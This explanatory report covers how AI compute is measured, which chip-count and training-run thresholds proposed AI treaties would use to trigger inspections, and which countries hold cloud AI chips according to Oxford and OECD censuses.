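# Where the world's AI computing power is, and which states an inspection threshold would reach

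## AI compute, how it is measured, and what an inspection threshold does

AI compute is the capacity of specialised computer chips to do the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial-intelligence models. In recent years researchers have drafted several international agreements to restrict or supervise the most powerful models, and most of the drafts work by controlling the chips. Some drafts require a country to accept inspectors once it holds more than a set amount of AI compute, or once somebody on its territory trains a model with more than a set amount of arithmetic. A rule that opens a site or a state to inspection because of the hardware there is a possession trigger, and one that does so because of a model trained there is a training-run trigger. The amount set for either trigger largely decides which countries the inspectors visit.

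### Why the proposals count chips

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To train one, a developer feeds it text, computes how far its predictions miss, adjusts all the parameters slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. No single chip has enough memory or speed for this, so developers split the work across thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips designed for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend. These chips exchange partial results continuously. Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but a company with hundreds of millions of users still needs a great many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working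 for multiple months.

Anyone can copy software in seconds, and skill moves with the people who have it, but a chip is a physical object that draws power and gives off heat, and very few firms can make a good one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how narrow the supply chain is. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier accelerators need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

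AI chips are only comparatively easy to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the buildings that house only about 15% of them. Epoch was looking for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, an inspection trigger depends on where the hardware is, and knowing who owns it often doesn't reveal that. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards and not rely on finding secret data centres afterwards.

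A more basic objection is that a stock of chips is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart grant that the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and Baker and colleagues warn that a state could perfectly verify a limit on computation that does not address the original worry. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. The proposals use compute anyway, mostly because inspectors can check it.

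### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. The relation is the one between kilometres and kilometres per hour:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that became the field's yardstick, has a peak speed of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them have a combined peak of roughly 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take a million seconds, or under twelve days. Real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If the chips sustain a third of their peak, the run takes about five weeks. A developer with only a thousand H100s could finish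 the same run in a little under a year, so even a modest stock of hardware can cross a training-run trigger given enough time.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing speed of one H100. For example, Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 is a single cabinet with 72 GPUs, each with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to Nvidia's specifications. Together they reach 72 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing that by the H100's 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s gives about 180 H100-equivalents, whereas an inspector who simply counted chips would record 72.

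The conversion uses only peak arithmetic speed. Memory and networking also affect how fast a model trains, and the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a treaty would need to specify the precision before anyone could compare two sites. It would also need to list which chips count. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis. Future "inference-only" chips could be harder to classify. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday described a proposal for such chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training new ones. A site full of them could have the same measured speed as one that trains frontier models.

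Power draw gives a rough cross-check on compute from outside the building, provided the age of the chips is known. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb is 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW per 1,000. They take it from Nvidia's datasheet for an eight-chip H100 server, which lists a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. The rule is therefore somewhat low for H100s at full load, but it is too high for newer chips. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kW, so 10,000 H100-equivalents of that generation need only 6 or 7 MW, and a 10 MW hall full of such racks holds about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

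Larger sites are also easier to detect. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images, while 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

The remaining unit is the cluster, a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. For a long time, a cluster occupied one building or campus. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out a large run together, which would make it harder to say what counts as one cluster. It also matters whether a threshold applies to each site or to a country's total. A country with twenty separate sites of 900 H100-equivalents each would not trigger inspections under a threshold of 1,000 per site, but its total of 18,000 would be eighteen times a threshold of 1,000 per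 country.

### What an inspection involves

Inspection would start with each government declaring its AI data centres when it joins an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to bring most existing hardware under supervision. A declaration is worth little on its own, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

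In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version of inspection, international inspectors then visit the data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start at once if they had physical access.

Monitoring continues after the visit for as long as the agreement lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten list tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared workloads to check that the operator did what it reported. If doubt remains, the operator switches the hardware off and inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

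Inspectors mostly need a reliable chip count for a possession trigger, but for a training-run trigger they need to know what the chips have been doing, possibly for months, without obtaining the developer's code or model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator keeps a register of chip activity, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They rate this goal as difficult and say that most of the techniques in their report need years of research first. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, but expect that states could get around the technical methods, whether inside the chips or attached to them, until there is substantial progress.

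Inspectors also need permission to enter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, separates methods that need little or no access, such as satellite imagery, from those that need the approval of the state under suspicion. A treaty with a trigger is a way to get that approval in advance. Baker and colleagues add that other parties could treat a later refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of three types of nuclear agreement, concludes that verifying AI rules could become about as manageable as verifying those agreements was, provided that governments prepare well beforehand, including by developing methods for checking hardware without exposing secrets.

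### Naming states and setting a line

A rule can name the countries it applies to, as American export controls on AI chips do. Baker and colleagues put the number of restricted countries at over a dozen. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on China again, this time covering chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An inspection treaty between only the United States and China would also name its states.

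An inspection threshold applies to any state whose AI computing power exceeds a set level, and a state that drops below that level is no longer subject to inspection. This is more even-handed than naming states in one respect, because a newcomer that builds a huge data centre comes under the rule without a new negotiation. But AI hardware is very unevenly spread, with the United States and China far ahead, so any threshold will in effect single out particular countries.

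Imagine four states whose largest sites hold 300,000, 40,000, 3,000 and 200 H100-equivalents. A line at 100,000 catches one of them, a line at 10,000 catches two, and a line at 1,000 catches three. A negotiator who has seen the map can choose the countries by choosing the number. (The proposed lines start as low as sixteen H100s, which would catch all four.)

There is a diplomatic precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no country but fits exactly five. The others that signed accepted inspections of their nuclear material. Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalled in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries suspected talk of AI safety might be a way to block their access to AI, like another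 non-proliferation treaty. A compute threshold differs from the 1967 date because states can still cross it in either direction. It would also put the heaviest inspection burden on the states with the most hardware, whereas the nuclear treaty put it on those without weapons. Whether that would reassure these countries probably depends on how low the threshold is set, because lowering it brings in more and more actors, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

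Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls keep AI compute concentrated in a few places, fewer governments have to take part for verification to work.

### No such agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force opens a state to inspection because of its AI hardware or its training runs.

The closest the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have come to mutual inspection is an agreement to talk. At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry described regular talks on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices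 for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither the channel nor the exchange would let either country inspect the other's data centres. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a notification mechanism possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The same report quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so a treaty with foreign inspectors looks unlikely for now.

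The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in convening discussions about non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

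Researchers are further along than governments in working out how to verify commitments on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 24 November, compares ways the two countries could check each other's commitments. The group, which includes both Chinese and Western scholars, says that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, more testing and more contact with officials.

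The thresholds are only proposals, but the hardware is already in place. Anyone with a reasonable map of it can work out which states a given threshold would reach before a government signs anything.

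## The thresholds that have been proposed, and how they convert into numbers of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight draft treaties and policy papers and found that only four give a figure for the amount of compute that would trigger supervision. The strictest of the four would monitor any cluster of more than sixteen H100s, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The most permissive sets its top hardware limit at roughly 100,000 H100s.

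### The levels in the proposals

The lowest thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the articles of a treaty led by the United States and China.

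The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility, and could use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be banned above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. Developers have already published the parameters of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from running them, but could stop anyone from changing them much.

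The hardware rule would require each government to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a facility that it has declared to the treaty's technical body and that inspectors can visit. Of the four proposals, this one comes closest to a rule triggered simply by possessing chips.

The training ban is deliberately set below the amount of compute developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues want some margin because better algorithms will make models trained with the same compute more capable. Their precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They call all their numbers best guesses. The head of the technical body could change the numbers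 at once in an emergency, but a change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). His worked example would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and cap the speed at which anyone runs a finished model at 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would register runs above 10^25 FLOP in a US government database. Koopmanschap and Barten call this licensing, a word Aguirre uses in the step's title, but the rule requires only registration. He would also require chips in any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. This hardware lock might spare inspectors some visits.

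Aguirre counts more arithmetic towards a model's total than developers usually do. He includes preparing the data, any later fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model whose output the new model learned from. A small model that learned from a very large one therefore has the large model's whole total added to its own, and could exceed his limit even if its own training took little arithmetic.

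According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, uses the same two training levels, requiring a licence from 10^25 FLOP and banning training above 10^27. Its hardware limits are ten times lower than Aguirre's, with a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s and a ban above 10^19. It would also require a licence for modifications that make an existing model more capable, but sets no FLOP figure for these.

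*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster only as examples of figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing them brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, list the paper as proposing a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading may well be what the group had in mind. Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on how to revise a limit than on where to start it, and suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best.

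| Proposal | Training: supervision from | Training: ban above | Hardware: supervision from | Hardware: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | more than 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (as an example) | 10^25 FLOP (in Koopmanschap and Barten's reading) | 10^20 FLOP/s (as an example) | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
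| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model |

The other four proposals do not set a threshold. They are Wasil and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. All four are mainly about how inspectors could verify compliance with whatever limit governments set. Scher and Thiergart ask whether a regime should monitor data centres above 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, but conclude that nobody can answer this with current information.

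Setting a threshold is hard partly because it depends on which activity is dangerous. Training a model from scratch usually takes the most hardware, while a laptop can run a small finished model. Better algorithms also reduce the hardware needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. In the easiest case they can imagine, inspectors would watch the world's 50 largest data centres. They think inspectors would more likely have to watch far more, especially as time goes on.

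### The covered chip cluster, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues would require any "covered chip cluster" to be kept in a monitored facility. The term means any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with either more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s.

Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of 16 × 989 = 15,824 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, where one TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues also express the limit in total processing performance (TPP), a measure from American export controls that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. One H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, which matches the figure above only because sixteen is both the number of chips and the number of bits. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, so a state can't move a site across the hardware limit by choosing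 a different number format.

The memory limit is 1,280 GB, sixteen times the 80 GB on an H100. Scher and colleagues added it to prevent illicit training spread over many small groups of chips. For some chips, the memory limit is tighter than the speed limit. Nvidia's H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit, while seventeen are needed to exceed the speed limit.

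It could also cover equipment that few people would call an AI cluster. Fifty-four gaming cards with 24 GB each hold 1,296 GB, although together they are much slower than sixteen H100s. Whether they count depends on the list of AI chips, which Scher and colleagues leave to a later annex, but their working definition allows for hardware repurposed for AI.

Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 Gbit/s between separate machines, or have been networked to work on a task together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people with a few chips at home should not reach it.

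The bandwidth test would be weak on its own. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training spread over separate groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required, with comparable results. A developer could probably stay under 25 Gbit/s and still train across several sites. The test of whether chips work together covers this case in principle, but an inspector has to know what the chips are doing to apply it.

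The draft's location test is very broad. One of its examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, and they don't have to be connected by cable. On a literal reading, they would count even if they belonged to three companies renting space from the same landlord. Two such servers would not count, because they hold exactly sixteen chips and the definition requires more than sixteen.

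Another example is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 cabinet, which is equivalent to about 180 H100s, or eleven times the threshold. The draft also lists a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips (each slightly slower than an H100), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and "every supercomputer", which presumably includes many machines used for weather forecasting and physics.

Owners could keep smaller sets of chips outside the monitored facilities, as long as they did not pool them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments would not be allowed to break up an existing cluster to get below the threshold. Owners of a cluster just above the threshold might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider very burdensome because cloud customers already use chips remotely.

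Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave memory speed and networking out of the main trigger and save them for follow-up checks, because they think both are too complex and variable for a clear rule.

### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough not to affect ordinary people. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and a few old games consoles would not reach the limit. Scher and colleagues also accept that small clusters are hard to find, and say they stopped at sixteen partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

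They also wanted a number low enough to limit how much training an unmonitored owner could do. They estimate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. An unmonitored owner could therefore reach the monitoring threshold easily, but reaching the ban would be, in their words, "somewhat impractical".

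That is a modest claim, since two years is a long time for a company racing its competitors but perhaps not for a government willing to wait. Scher and colleagues call the limit "plausibly sufficient", and only if combined with a ban on research into better AI algorithms, since such research would reduce the computing power a dangerous run needs. They also think the limit might have to fall to eight.

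### From FLOP to chips

The 7.3 days and the two years both come from the formula for training FLOP: chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved (utilisation) × time. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers (FP8). An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8, so sixteen of them sustain 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or 731 days.

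The choice of FP8 follows from how the draft counts operations. A developer would have to count the total operations in the format used or the equivalent in FP16, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, although it handles half as many bits as a 16-bit one. A developer who trains in FP8 would reach the limit in half the time it takes in FP16. TPP, the hardware measure, multiplies operations per second by bit length, so the difference cancels out.

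Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips needed to finish a run in a fixed time. In 90 days, one H100 at 50% of its FP8 peak does about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The table below starts from that figure, then varies some of the assumptions.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days, FP8, 50% of peak | FP16, 50% of peak | FP16, one third of peak | H100s for a full year, FP8, 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
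| 10^22 FLOP | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 260 | 390 | 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | 2,600 | 3,900 | 320 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 26,000 | 39,000 | 3,200 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 | 260,000 | 390,000 | 32,000 |

Scher and colleagues call their own parameters "realistic but optimistic", and DeepSeek-V3's training suggests they are more optimistic than realistic. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which match the H100 in 8-bit and 16-bit speed. That is equivalent to about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. For a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the first column of the table would predict about 390 chips, and the column for FP16 at a third of peak about 1,200. The first column is therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast, at least for a developer with DeepSeek's equipment.

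The lowest training threshold in the table is 10^22 FLOP, which two H100s, at roughly $31,000 each, would reach in about two months. A single state-owned laboratory or university department could trigger an inspection through its training while staying far below the hardware limit.

At 10^24 FLOP, the worry is that small groups of chips could work together. On the first column's assumptions, eight groups of sixteen H100s (128 chips in total), each group just small enough to go unmonitored, could complete a banned run in about 91 days if the slow connections between groups caused no delay, though in practice they would cause some. Scher and Thiergart, who expect the same evasion with sites of 5,000 chips, think a government that wanted to cheat could easily afford the extra expense, even if it came to 30%.

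### From FLOP/s to H100-equivalents

Aguirre and Miotti et al. both give their hardware limits as speeds, so dividing each limit by the speed of an H100 converts it into a number of chips. In FP16, the four limits are close to round numbers of H100s. In FP8, the same limits allow half as many chips. The last column of the table shows how long a cluster exactly at each limit would take, at 50% utilisation, to reach the corresponding training threshold.

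| Speed limit | Where it comes from | H100s, FP16 | H100s, FP8 | Time to the matching training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues, licence | 101 | 51 | 6.3 years to 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre, remote permission | 1,010 | 510 | 231 days to 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10,100 | 5,100 | 6.3 years to 10^27 FLOP |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre, cap on running a model | 101,000 | 51,000 | 231 days to 10^27 FLOP |

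The last column shows how well each hardware limit backs up the training limit. Under the limits of Miotti and colleagues, a cluster just small enough to escape a licence would need more than six years to complete a training run that requires one. That is too slow to be useful, so inspecting the hardware is nearly enough to check the training as well. Under Aguirre's limits, a cluster just below 10^18 FLOP/s could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in under eight months, so the authorities would have to rely much more on the developer registering the run.

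Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s also differs from the other three thresholds because it limits how fast a model may run. He treats the speed of the cluster running the model as an approximation of the model's speed. A company with a million H100s could arguably comply by never using more than a tenth of them for any one model.

### Counting chips or counting buildings

A treaty could also set its threshold by the size of a data centre. For example, Scher and Thiergart consider a rule requiring each country to disclose every data centre above 5 MW. Such a rule would be simple to write because a data centre has an address and an electricity contract.

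Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, as fewer than twenty fabrication plants are needed to make them. They argue against relying on a power threshold, partly because most data centres hold few AI chips. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that other kinds of computing used more than 80% of data centres' electricity. That share has probably fallen since then because companies have spent so much on AI hardware, but inspectors would still have to visit many buildings that host websites and company records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Some of these run classified government networks, and few states would open those to foreigners to enforce a rule about AI.

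A limit in megawatts also allows more computing over time, because chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the computing power that fits in a 10 MW building doubles about every eighteen months, with no change in the building's appearance.

The reply is that buildings are easier to see. The United Nations brief notes that the clusters and data centres behind large-scale AI are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Satellites can identify a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but they cannot count the chips inside. Factory records can tell inspectors about new chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that tracking only new production would leave the existing stock unmonitored. They add that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their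 share of the total.

The number of chips is a better legal trigger because it is closer to what the treaty is meant to limit. Buildings are a better place to start looking, at least for the larger sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments monitor both. In their draft, Scher and colleagues ask governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, so that an inspector who visits a declared building finds mainly the hardware that the treaty covers. They admit that the benefit might not justify the effort, since operators often house the two together. At a threshold of sixteen H100s, an inspector can learn almost nothing from the building, because three servers fit in any office.

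### Five levels

Five round numbers cover the range of hardware limits in these proposals: 16, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest comes from Scher and colleagues. The other four are the speed limits of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre, converted in FP16 and rounded. They were meant as levels for licences, remote permission or outright limits, so using them as the amounts of hardware that would trigger an inspection is an assumption. It seems a fair one, because a government could hardly enforce any of those rules abroad without some way to check the hardware.

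A state counts as inspected at a given level if any site on its territory exceeds that level. Running for 90 days at 50% of FP8 peak, a site with 16 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of about 10^23 FLOP. Under the same conditions, sites at the other four levels could complete about three quarters of a run of 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP respectively.

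## Mapping AI compute through public cloud regions

Cloud companies tell customers which chips they can rent and where. At one time Amazon offered its P4d machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, in only seven places: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. That list shows AI chips in the United States, South Korea, Japan, Germany and Ireland. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used such lists for six companies to make what they call the first attempt at a world map of this kind of hardware.

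Their map covers only the public cloud, which means computing that any paying customer can rent. Governments also run scientific supercomputers, and companies such as Meta run private clusters for themselves. Lehdonvirta and colleagues chose the public cloud because a great variety of developers use it and because much of the training of leading models takes place there. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives a more practical reason, which is that the owners of the other two kinds often publish no data. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics.)

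### How the census worked

Lehdonvirta and colleagues started with the six largest cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These six have the great majority of the cloud market in each part of the world. In October 2023 the researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region, a group of linked data centres in one area from which a company rents out computing. They found 187 regions and mapped them by the cities in their names. They counted each company's regions separately, so two companies with data centres around Frankfurt have two regions there.

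For each region, the researchers recorded whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips: the H100 (then the newest), the A100 (2020), the V100 (2017), and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to get around American export limits. No region offered the A800 or H800, so the researchers sorted countries by the other three. They treated the H100 and A100 as suited to training models, and the V100, whose peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about an eighth of the H100's, as suited mainly to running trained models.

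The study then counted the regions in each country and grouped the countries by the best chip on offer. A country with at least one region offering an A100 or an H100 is in the "Compute North", and a country with nothing better than a V100 is in the "Compute South". All other countries make up the "Compute Desert", whether they have cloud regions without AI chips or no regions at all.

| Group, October 2023 | Countries and territories |
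|---|---|
| Compute North (17) | United States, China, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Compute South (13) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Compute Desert, with cloud regions but no AI chips in them (9) | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

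South Korea shows how the rule works. It had five cloud regions, four of them with AI chips. Three of the four offered V100s, one offered A100s and none offered H100s. The single A100 region puts South Korea in the Compute North. It was probably Amazon's, since Seoul is on the list of places with P4d machines. Without those A100s, South Korea would have been in the Compute South.

Ten of the seventeen members of the Compute North depend in this way on a single region. For Israel, Italy and Sweden, that region was also the only one with AI chips of any kind. The line between the two groups is therefore quite fragile, but it does not affect a possession trigger at sixteen H100-equivalents, which applies regardless of what the chips are good for. The relevant set for that trigger is the thirty countries and territories in both groups together.

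### Why the older chips are spread more widely

The thirty places had 101 regions with AI chips. China had 27 and the United States 22, together nearly half the total. The American regions had much better hardware. Eight of the world's nine H100 regions were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands. China had nine regions with A100s and nineteen with V100s.

American export controls explain why Chinese cloud companies offered no H100s, but not why Brazil or Switzerland had only V100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies, who offered several explanations. New chips may reach customers near Nvidia first. Developers can also send a training job to an American data centre without losing much, so a cloud company gains little by building large training sites in many countries. Distance matters more when running a finished model,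 because users of a voice assistant, for example, notice the delay if the computer is on another continent. Companies therefore place the slower chips closer to their customers.

If this is right, a very low threshold for chip possession would subject many countries to inspection mostly because of chips that run models for local users. The treaty is mainly meant to address the training of new models, which mostly happens elsewhere.

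### The 2025 extension

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated their earlier exercise with more companies in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), which covers nine providers with about 70% of the global market. The three added providers are the European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The study is about how far countries control their own AI hardware, so it also covers who owns the data centres and who makes the chips.

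| | October 2023 census | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries and territories with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| of which with training hardware | 17 | 24 |
| of which with hardware for running models only | 13 | 9 |
| AI regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| AI regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| AI regions in the European Union | 9 | 27 |

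The largest change is in the European Union. The three new companies explain little of the growth, since European providers run only six of the 132 AI regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. Most of the rest must come from American or Chinese companies adding AI chips in Europe, or from the researchers counting more kinds of chip. (For 2023 the researchers give an EU total of 11, but the member states' rows add up to 9. The difference matches Indonesia's row in every column, so they probably included Indonesia by mistake.)

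The number of countries with training hardware rose from 17 to 24, while the total rose only from 30 to 33. Argentina, Chile and Peru, which each had one region with V100s in 2023, dropped off the list. In the 2025 study, Brazil is the only South American country with any AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa is the only African one. The companies may have withdrawn the old chips from sale, or the researchers may have stopped counting them. A treaty body that relied on such a list would have stopped looking at three countries where the hardware may still be in place.

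The Decoder reports 32 countries for the same study, and ITPro reports 33. The 2023 census counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China, and if the 2025 study did too, that could explain the difference. A treaty would presumably count Hong Kong as part of China, so there would be one fewer inspected state than places on the list. Taiwan's place in a treaty would be harder to settle.

### The automated version

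The Oxford group also described the method for the OECD in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). According to its *AI compute* page, the OECD has since replaced reading websites with software that queries the companies' systems directly and regularly updates the results. It records each availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region that contains one or more data centres.

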